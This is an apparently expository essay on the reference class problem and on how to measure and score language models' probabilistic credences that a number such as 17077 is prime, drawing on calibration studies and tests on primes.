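Like the licence plate, 17077 belongs to many reference classes with different shares of primes. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the *reference class problem*. John Venn discussed it in 1866. Hans Reichenbach, who defended a frequency theory of probability, proposed in 1949 using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics.

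Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid is 1% if we class him with everyone present, 90% with the scouts, and 67% with the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule doesn't help, because the narrowest class contains only Alfred.

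Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people if nobody were both. Only ten people paid, so at least one of them is both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he paid. Someone who answers 90% is in the same position as the bettor with the licence plate, because the answer already follows from the facts they have.

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the one on which probabilities are degrees of confidence, or credences, though people often think it affects only the frequency theory. He argues that an interpretation can avoid the problem only by constraining credences so little that it can't explain why they should guide action. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees that calling a probability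 a credence doesn't solve the problem, since we still need to know which objective facts should constrain the credence.

Hájek's partial remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. The number 17077 then has no unconditional probability of being prime, only probabilities given particular descriptions of it. Each row of the credence table is such a probability, and the rows don't contradict each other. He concedes that this leaves open the practical question of what a person should condition on when they have to act.

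Reichenbach's rule works much better for a number's arithmetic properties than it did for Alfred, because each check for a small divisor leaves a narrower class that still has plenty of members to count. It is harder to account for how the number was chosen for the question, since 17077 could have come from any of the four rows.

### Integers of that size, or the numbers in the test?

The uniform class doesn't depend on anyone's plans. Two laboratories that score different models on uniform integers between 1,000 and 20,000 will agree on the base rate. The exact limits matter little, because the share of primes is 11.0% in that range and 11.3% from 1 to 20,000. The uniform class is also the right one for the licence plate and for a number drawn at random by a computer.

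A test that draws integers uniformly at random poorly represents the questions people ask. Half of all integers are even, and hardly anyone needs help deciding whether 16450 is prime. A uniform test is also inefficient. Of 1,000 numbers drawn from the test range, about 110 are prime, about 840 are composites with a factor below 30, and only about 48 are composites of the harder kind that Narayanan and Kapoor used. A model that never answers "prime" would score 89%, only 11 points below a perfect model.

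One argument for treating the numbers in the test set as the comparable ones is that the score is computed on those numbers. If half of the numbers in a test are prime, a forecaster who gives them an average probability of 11% is badly calibrated on that test, whatever its reasons. This standard seems fair in most forecasting. For example, a weather forecaster who moves to a desert should start giving lower chances of rain.

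Unlike a weather forecaster, who can look out of the window, each model in these tests received one number at a time and, as far as the papers describe, no information about the others. The researchers set the base rate by choosing the numbers, and Zhang and colleagues used only primes in one test because they wanted false factorisations that they could check. A reasoner who gave 17077 an 11% probability of being prime in that test made no avoidable mistake. Scoring it against a target of 100% would penalise it for not knowing that every number in the test was prime.

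The objection weakens if the model has information about the test. Zhang and colleagues published their data, and Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' answers. A model later trained on this material could have learned which 500 numbers they used, and a reasoner with that knowledge ought to use it. Its score would then measure memory, so researchers have good reason to draw new numbers.

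### The numbers that people write about

A language model gets information about one population, the text it trains on. During the first and longest stage of training, the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the model to give more probability to the word that came next. The penalty is the log score, which is proper. So if the text "Is 17077 a prime number?" comes up, the model minimises its expected penalty by giving "yes" a probability equal to how often texts like that one continue with "yes".

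McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, found that training a model to predict text affects its answers even when the task involves no chance. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did well on the linear function (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet, but poorly on another linear function with no special use. A model's answers about primes probably also lean towards whichever answer is more common in text.

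This population is arguably also the right one for a reasoner to use, because the fact that someone asks about a number is evidence about it. If people only ask about integers that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, then 41% of the eligible numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime (2,094 of 5,068). Teachers who set exercises probably include a higher share of primes than that, and so do writers who mention a number because it is prime.

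Nobody can count this population the way they can count integers, though, and how often "yes" appears in text depends on who was writing and why. Text also contains mistakes, and training on it rewards a model for predicting them. Later fine-tuning can completely change the default answer, as it may have done with GPT-4. McCoy and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their analysis.

Also, numbers that appear in similar text are not necessarily similar. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) reports that the models Olmo and Llama called the prime 10463 composite and gave the factors 103 and 101, whose product is 10403. The study traced the error to the pieces "104" and "63" occurring together with the word "prime". A prompt about a telephone number ending in 10463 again produced 103 as a factor. For these models, the cases most like "Is 10463 prime?" included a telephone number, which is a poor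 guide to divisibility. Text frequencies explain what credence a model is likely to have, but they justify it only to the extent that the people who wrote the text chose their numbers in the same way as the person asking.

### Numbers that the model can't tell apart

A fourth class consists of the integers that match 17077 in every feature the model can compute. This is the class that fits a bounded reasoner, because a reasoner must give the same credence to two numbers it cannot tell apart.

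Roth and Tolbert make this idea precise. They call a forecaster consistent with a reference class if its average prediction over the class is close to the actual frequency there. They ask for consistency on every class that someone can identify with limited computation and data, a condition known as *multicalibration*. This resembles Kosoy's result that an optimal estimator is calibrated on every recognisable class that isn't too rare.

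Their main argument is that disagreement between forecasters can be used to improve them. Suppose two forecasters give very different predictions for a large share of cases, and consider the group where the first gives much higher credences than the second. The actual frequency in that group can't be close to both forecasters' average credences, so at least one of them is wrong about the group, and each can be checked against data. Correcting a forecaster that is wrong reduces its squared error, which can't fall below 0, so the process has to end with the two in near agreement. The problem of choosing which numbers are comparable remains for a single number but shrinks when there are many.

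For example, suppose one forecaster gives every integer between 1,000 and 20,000 an 11% chance of being prime, and another first checks whether any of the ten smallest primes divides the integer. They disagree most about the 3,000 integers that none of those primes divide. Since 70% of these are prime, the first forecaster has to raise its probability for them.

The argument doesn't settle the disagreement over GPT-4, because Roth and Tolbert assume that all the cases come from one distribution. One forecaster could give the survivors 70% because it expects uniform integers, and another 95% because it expects a quiz like Chen and colleagues'. Each would be right about its own population. Counting more cases won't show which forecast to use until someone specifies where the numbers come from.

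It is also unclear what a language model "can compute". If it may write out its work, it can do the 31 divisions that settle 17077, and its target is 100%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer that has to answer in a single step can't test primality, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, but they add that this applies only above a certain size of number. The transformer with calculated weights from the previous section finds the smallest prime factor of every number up to 99,999 in one pass, so at least one transformer can test all the numbers in the GPT-4 tests that way.

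The fairer standard is to group numbers by the features a model could have computed with the time and working space the prompt allowed, even though researchers can only estimate what those are. Grouping them by the features the model does compute is the most useful way to describe what it knew, but is too lenient as a standard. For the March GPT-4, those features would be the last digit and perhaps little else, so a number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would get a credence of about 28% in the uniform population and 75% in the final test. A model that ignored the digits altogether would meet this standard by answering 11% for every number, and Hacking's rules permitted this too.

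### Should the prompt state how the number was chosen?

The four classes differ mainly in what they assume about the source of the number, which researchers could state in the prompt. For example, the prompt might explain that a computer tossed a fair coin and picked a random prime between 1,000 and 20,000 for heads or a random composite from the same range for tails. The correct probability is then 50% for a model that does no arithmetic, 95% for one that has ruled out divisors below 30, and 100% for one that has ruled out every possible divisor. A model that answers 11% or 70% has either ignored the coin or failed to apply the correction. Researchers can find out which by changing the odds of the coin.

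A prompt that explains how the test numbers were chosen can give away part of the answer. Describing the all-prime test gives away all of it. Describing Narayanan and Kapoor's set reveals that no prime below 30 divides the number, which saves the model ten divisions. The test also then partly measures whether the model can use a stated base rate, which is a different skill from judging numbers. Ordinary users almost never explain where their number came from, so a model that does well with the explanation may still do badly without it.

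A reasoner who isn't told where a number came from has to spread its credence over the possible sources. Suppose it thinks the number is equally likely to be a uniform integer or to come from a quiz like the final version of Chen and colleagues' test. Before looking at the number, its credence in "prime" should be halfway between 11% and 50%, which is 31%. Then it sees 17077 and rules out the divisors below 30. Only 16% of uniform integers pass those checks, but 53% of the quiz numbers do, so the quiz is now 77% likely to be the source. The reasoner's credence that 17077 is prime is then 89%. This figure depends on the even split between the two sources, which is a guess. The guess matters less as the checks continue, because after the division by 127 every source gives 100%.

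Researchers who leave the source of the numbers out of the prompt can still keep their own choice of numbers from deciding the result by publishing each number with its smallest prime factor and the model's answer. Readers can then give more or less weight to primes, even numbers or products of two large primes, and calculate the score for whatever population of numbers they care about. Chen and colleagues released their data, so readers can do this for the 1,000 numbers in their final test. They can learn very little about hard composites, however, because only about 27 of the composites in that test have no factor below 30.

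## How can a language model's credences about primes be measured, and what do tests show?

If a model answers "no" when someone asks whether 17077 is prime, its credence could be almost anything below 50%. Researchers have four main ways to measure it more precisely. They can read the probability the model gives to the word "yes", ask it to state a percentage, ask the same question many times and count the yeses, or offer it a choice between bets.

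These numbers may not be credences. *On the attribution of confidence* (2024), a philosophical paper, distinguishes whether language models have credences from whether the techniques for measuring them are reliable. A number can be scored against the truth even if it is not a credence. But the four methods can give very different numbers for the same model.

### Reading the probability of "yes"

A language model computes a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A researcher who can see these probabilities can ask the model whether a number is prime, add up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and their variants, do the same for "no", and divide the first total by the sum of the two. The result is unreliable if both totals are small, for example because the model was likely to begin with "Let's check".

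The probability that a model answers "yes" may differ from its credence that the number is prime. Fine-tuning rewards good answers, and a model with a credence of 45% does best by always answering "no". If it were tuned perfectly for accuracy, it would therefore give "yes" a probability of zero.

The effect shows up even when the right probability can be worked out from the prompt. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) told models that a bag held 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, then had them fill in the colour that someone drew. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, but the right figure is about 50%. On the marble problems and a set of similar word problems, all twelve fine-tuned models did worse than a fixed rule that gives 70% to the more numerous option. In the eight models that they could also test before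 fine-tuning, fine-tuning made the probabilities much less spread out across the possible answers.

The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the first option in the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B favoured the second. A test should therefore ask both whether 17077 is "prime or composite" and whether it is "composite or prime", and average the results.

A variant called P(True) measures the probability after the model has answered. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question with its own full answer, has it judge the answer true or false, and reads the probability of "true". When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the prime 10733, it said the number was 3 × 3577, which is actually 10731. In a separate session it correctly said that 3 doesn't divide 10733. Judging its own answer could help a model if it makes that check,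 or hurt if it takes the false factorisation as evidence that the number is composite.

### Asking for a percentage

Researchers can ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a number, even if its token probabilities are hidden. They most often ask how confident the model is in its answer, which is not the same as the probability that the number is prime. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) converts a "yes" at confidence c to a probability of c, and a "no" at confidence c to 1 − c. So "no, 95% sure" means a 5% chance that the number is prime. If the number is composite, the Brier penalty is 0.0025, but a researcher who forgot to convert would record 0.9025.

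The scale can also limit the confidence a model can report. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a hybrid method in which the model writes "0." and the researchers read the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. They count each digit as the middle of its range, so a 9 stands for 0.95 and no confidence can exceed 95%. This suits hard questions, but a reasoner should be almost certain about even numbers, which make up half of all integers. Someone who knew the right answer for every number but could never report more than 95% would have an average log score of 0.051. That is worse than the 0.020 that a calibrated reasoner who had only tried dividing by the primes below 100 would score on numbers between 1,000 and 20,000.

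Models also tend to state too much confidence. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that this overconfidence is systematic and that reinforcement learning, a common form of later training, can make it worse.

### Asking many times

If a model answers "prime" in seven of ten fresh attempts, one can take its credence to be 70%. This assumes that the model answers at random in proportion to its credence, which a sensible reasoner wouldn't do. A reasoner who knows only that a number between 1,000 and 20,000 isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 should give it a 48% chance of being prime on average, and should answer "composite" nearly every time. Counting its "prime" answers would therefore give a credence of about 0% for most of these numbers.

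Asking a model the same question repeatedly may just repeat a mistake. Zhang and colleagues raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0 to 0.6 and 0.9, and the error rates stayed about as high. GPT-4 was wrong on about three quarters of a test made up only of primes, so more random answers should have brought its error rate closer to a half. Since this didn't happen, the model was probably putting nearly all its probability on one answer.

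Even if a model answered in proportion to its credence, measuring that credence would take many attempts per number. Suppose the model has correctly ruled out every number with a prime factor below 30 and answers "prime" 69.8% of the time for each number left. Estimating its credence from ten attempts per number would raise its Brier score from 0.033 to 0.037 through chance alone. About 25 of the 906 composites left would get "prime" on all ten attempts, and any one of them would make the log score infinite.

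*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared the two approaches on forecasts of real events. Taking the share of yeses in ten answers was significantly less accurate than asking for a probability. The effects on calibration were mixed. GPT-5 ranked highest under every method, which suggests that a large difference between models can show up even when the method is poor.

### Offering bets

Betting is the method closest to the definition of a credence used here, and it has been tried with primes. In the undated blog post *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, kosti told models to act as perfectly rational gamblers facing one roll of a fair 1024-sided die. Bet A pays 50 if the roll is prime, and bet B pays b if it isn't. The models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and kosti varied b to find where each model changed its choice.

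If p is the chance of a prime, bet A is worth 50p on average and bet B is worth b(1 − p). These are equal when p = b/(50 + b), so the value of b at which a player switches gives the player's implied p. There are 172 primes up to 1024, so the true value of p is 16.8%, and a player who knew this would switch to bet B once b exceeded 10.09.

The models, from about mid-2025, were far from this. Claude Sonnet 4 had an implied probability of about 0.0001, since it preferred bet B until the payout fell to about 0.005, against 50 for a prime. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 erred in the other direction, and Mistral Large varied most. But when kosti asked the models directly for the probability, again without reasoning, they all gave close estimates.

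So the models had a good estimate available but didn't use it in their bets, probably because they had to answer with a single letter and couldn't first work out that a 16.8% chance of 50 beats an 83.2% chance of 5. The bets tested that calculation as well as the knowledge of primes. A simpler test would offer the same prize either way, say 50 if 17077 is prime or 50 if a hundred-sided die shows 38 or less, and vary the die's threshold until the model switches.

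With light reasoning, GPT-4o gave 14.4% for the die. It estimated the number of primes as 1024/ln 1024, which is too low. The error would rarely matter in kosti's game, since someone who believed 14.4% would choose wrongly only when bet B paid between 8.43 and 10.09. The die also tests only the share of primes in a range, so no model had to look at the digits of a particular number.

Comparisons on subjects other than primes don't show which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies, some favouring stated percentages, others token probabilities, and others agreement between repeated answers. It finds that the ranking of these methods can change with how researchers evaluate them, even for the same answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues that every study should name the signal it tests. For ordinary users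 the stated percentage matters most, because it is the only signal they see.

### A yardstick for the scores

A Brier score of 0.05 means little by itself. For integers drawn uniformly from 1,000 to 20,000, we can calculate what reasoners with different amounts of arithmetic would score. Suppose a reasoner checks certain primes as divisors without mistakes, gives 0 to every number that one of them divides, and gives all the others the same credence. If S numbers are left, the right credence is q = 2,094/S, because the range has 2,094 primes. Over all 19,001 integers, the average scores are

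Brier = (2,094/19,001) × (1 − q)

log = (S/19,001) × (−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)).

| Divisors ruled out | Numbers left | Credence in each | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19,001 | 11.0% | 0.098 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 9,500 | 22.0% | 0.086 | 0.264 |
| 2 and 5 (the last digit) | 7,600 | 27.6% | 0.080 | 0.235 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 5,068 | 41.3% | 0.065 | 0.181 |
| primes up to 7 | 4,344 | 48.2% | 0.057 | 0.158 |
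| primes up to 17 | 3,434 | 61.0% | 0.043 | 0.121 |
| primes up to 29 | 3,000 | 69.8% | 0.033 | 0.097 |
| primes up to 97 | 2,187 | 95.7% | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| primes up to 139 | 2,094 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Also taking each number's size into account would improve these Brier scores by less than 0.001. The test in the last row fully determines whether a number is prime, because 139 is the largest prime whose square is below 20,000.

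Giving every number a 0% chance of being prime produces a Brier score of 0.110 and an infinite log score, and giving every number 50% produces scores of 0.25 and 0.693. A model's Brier score is evidence that it used the digits only if it is below 0.098. A test on 1,000 numbers is enough for most purposes, because chance would typically move the Brier score by only about 0.003 for a reasoner who has ruled out divisibility by the primes up to 29.

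### Finding which divisors a model checks

A single score can't show whether a model's errors come from too little arithmetic or poor calibration. Suppose a model correctly checks divisibility by every prime up to 29, but then gives 95% to each number left, when 69.8% of them are prime. Its Brier score is 0.043, the same as for a calibrated reasoner who checked only the primes up to 17. The overconfident model has a worse log score, 0.148 against 0.121, but that doesn't show what the model did wrong.

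Grouping the composites by their smallest prime factor does. The table gives the average credence that three calibrated reasoners would have in each group. (A fifth of the numbers whose smallest prime factor is 3 end in 5, so the last digit is enough to rule those out.)

| Smallest prime factor | Composites in the range | Checks the last digit | Checks up to 7 | Checks up to 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
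| 2 | 9,501 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3,166 | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,266 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 724 | 27.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 11 to 29 | 1,344 | 27.6% | 48.2% | 0 |
| 31 to 139 | 906 | 27.6% | 48.2% | 69.8% |
| none (primes) | 2,094 | 27.6% | 48.2% | 69.8% |

The overconfident model would give a probability of 0 to any multiple of 19, 23 or 29, while the reasoner who stopped checking for factors at 17 would give 61% to those with no prime factor of 17 or less.

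Real models' checks will be unreliable, and the groups can also be used to measure how often they miss a factor. A model should give a number a credence near 0 if it finds a factor of 7, and the same credence as any other number that passed if it misses one. If its average credence is 12% for composites whose smallest factor is 7 and 48% for those with no factor below 30, it is catching the factor of 7 about three quarters of the time. If it gives primes a much higher credence than composites with no factor below 30, it is using information that division by small primes doesn't provide, perhaps memorized lists of primes.

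Nobody seems to have published such a table for a language model, but there is some evidence about which remainders models work out internally. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) uses simple classifiers, called *probes*, trained to read a number's remainder from a model's internal state. It scores them on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The probes could nearly always read remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, as expected, since these depend only on the last digit. For short numbers that fit in a single token, scores for remainders on division by 7 were at chance in smaller models but reached 84.4 in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

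The probes did worse on longer numbers. For numbers up to 999,999, which the models read as two or three tokens, they identified the remainder on division by 7 no better than chance. A number like 17077 usually takes two tokens. If the models' answers depended only on what these probes could read, the models would use the last digit to rule out multiples of 2 and 5 but would not test for divisibility by 7. That corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.080, or 0.065 if they could also test for divisibility by 3. The probes read the middle layer at one position, so the remainder could still appear elsewhere in the network.

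Even when a remainder is readable, the model may not use it. A reader of *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, couldn't reliably recognise multiples of 7 below 100 when asked to count down and replace each multiple with another word. This is only one user's report, but it involves much smaller numbers than 17077.

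Checking a larger number for divisors requires multiplications that a model may get wrong. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026), GPT-5.2 multiplied pairs of whole numbers and replied with only the product. It was right for every pair with both numbers up to 126, and its first mistake was 127 × 82, for which it gave 10314 instead of 10414. Ruling out 127 as a divisor of 17077 requires knowing that 127 × 134 is 17018, and both of those factors are just above 126. GPT-5.2 probably gets many larger products right, but a credence that depends on them shouldn't be 100%.

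### What the tests on primes have measured

Most tests of language models on primes record whether the answers are right, but not the models' credences. The best known is Zhang and colleagues' test on 500 primes. They attribute the models' false factorisations to answering too early and then having to make the rest of the reply fit that answer. Across the study's three kinds of question, GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 98.40% of the time. Even when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it justified nearly all its wrong answers to these questions with claims that it would reject in a separate session.

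Later studies have also tested only primes. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a large test of false statements by 14 models, used a prompt that requires a yes or no first and a factorisation after a no. *SCE* (2025), which detects errors by comparing several answers, used 500 primes from the same range and wrote "No, it is not a prime number." for its false answers. An error detector could therefore score perfectly on that set by flagging every "no", without checking whether any number is prime.

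Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, included composites and let the models write out their reasoning. Around New Year 2025, they gave five models 25 numbers of 1 to 54 digits, three times each. OpenAI's o1 did best. The other four, including the smaller o1-mini, did worse, at similar levels. The most common mistakes were on large primes.

The models' answers about numbers one less than a power of 2 are more informative. The models recognised the Mersenne primes whatever their size, but often called composites of the same form prime, including 2²⁷ − 1, which is a multiple of 7. Before any division, the rule that Grantham and Granville tested gives a credence of about 30% to 2²⁹ − 1 and about 28% to 2³¹ − 1, so a reasoner who had done no more work should answer "composite" to both. The models were right about 2³¹ − 1, a famous prime, and often wrong about numbers like 2²⁹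 − 1, which suggests that they recalled the Mersenne primes and treated the form itself as a sign of primality.

A score on these 25 numbers is weak evidence of how well a model would do on numbers in general. According to *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the researchers copied some of the long primes from Wikipedia and picked other numbers by hand, as randomly as they could. A model may have seen the Wikipedia primes in training. Also, at an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of a score on 25 numbers is about 8 percentage points, and repeating the same 25 questions three times does not reduce it.

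The published evidence therefore covers models' yes-or-no answers about particular numbers and their credences about a die, but nobody seems to have tested their credences that particular numbers are prime. A calibration test of these would be easy to run, since a short program can label every integer in the range as prime or not.

### Training for better probabilities

Two recent training methods could improve the numbers that such a test would collect. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of twelve models to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt. One version was trained on the exact probability of each possible next token, and the other on random draws from the distribution. Both methods reduced the error on kinds of distribution not used in training, typically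 by a factor of two to four, but some models got worse at arithmetic.

That loss matters for primes because a credence about a number is only as good as the arithmetic behind it. Baldelli and colleagues also trained the models on a different problem, matching a probability given in the prompt, like the 50.2% for the marbles. A question about whether 17077 is prime gives no probability, so the model has to work one out from the digits.

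The other method trains the stated confidence directly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, this training reduced the Brier score from 0.312 to 0.228 on questions unlike those in the training data, when the researchers read confidence from the ten digits. That is a large improvement, but always answering 50% would score 0.25. These figures aren't comparable with the yardstick above, because the questions were harder to be sure about than whether an even number is prime.

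### When the model can write or run code

Every intermediate credence in the yardstick assumes that the reasoner stops early, but a model that can write out its working can finish all 31 divisions for 17077. *You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime* uses a smaller example, for which dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is enough. Someone who has done those divisions can be more than 99.99% sure that 53 is prime. A reasoner who was 99.99% sure about each of the 19,001 integers in the range would expect about two mistakes in the whole list.

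A model can make mistakes in written division, so its target credence is a little below 100%. Suppose it checks 2, 3 and 5 perfectly and misses any other prime factor 1% of the time. Of the 5,068 numbers without a factor of 2, 3 or 5, 2,974 are composite, and at most about 30 of those would pass every check. The credence for a number that passes should be at least 98.6%. If the model runs a short program instead, the only doubts left are whether the program has a bug and whether the model copied the number correctly.

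The gap between what models can do with and without written reasoning has grown. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gain in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning. A test that forbids it therefore measures an ability that improves slowly and matters mainly when a model answers at once.

When a model can use a tool, the useful credence is its probability of being right without one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models decide whether to call a tool, using 18 settings, one of which has a tool for checking primes. The models called tools too often, averaging more than one call per task even though they could do many of the tasks unaided. Sun and colleagues then trained a probe for each model to predict, from its internal state before it wrote anything,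 whether it would fail without the tool. Given one task that the model would fail and one that it would get right, the probes ranked the failure as riskier between 89% and 96% of the time. These figures cover all the settings together, so they don't show how well the probes did on primes.

The timing of the question therefore matters. *Position* describes asking a model, before it answers, how likely it is to be right. A model that can divide or run code should say nearly 100% for 17077, while its credence that the number is prime should still be 10%. Its confidence can't be converted into a probability that 17077 is prime, because it hasn't yet chosen an answer.

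Researchers who want to study intermediate credences can forbid written working and tools, though they can't fully control what a model computes in a single pass. They can also use numbers too long for the working they allow. A model that may write a page but not run code can check whether any of the ten primes up to 29 divides a random 1,024-bit number. If none does, its credence that the number is prime should rise from one in 710 to about one in 112. If the model may also run a Miller–Rabin test, its credence should move almost all the way to 0 or 1.
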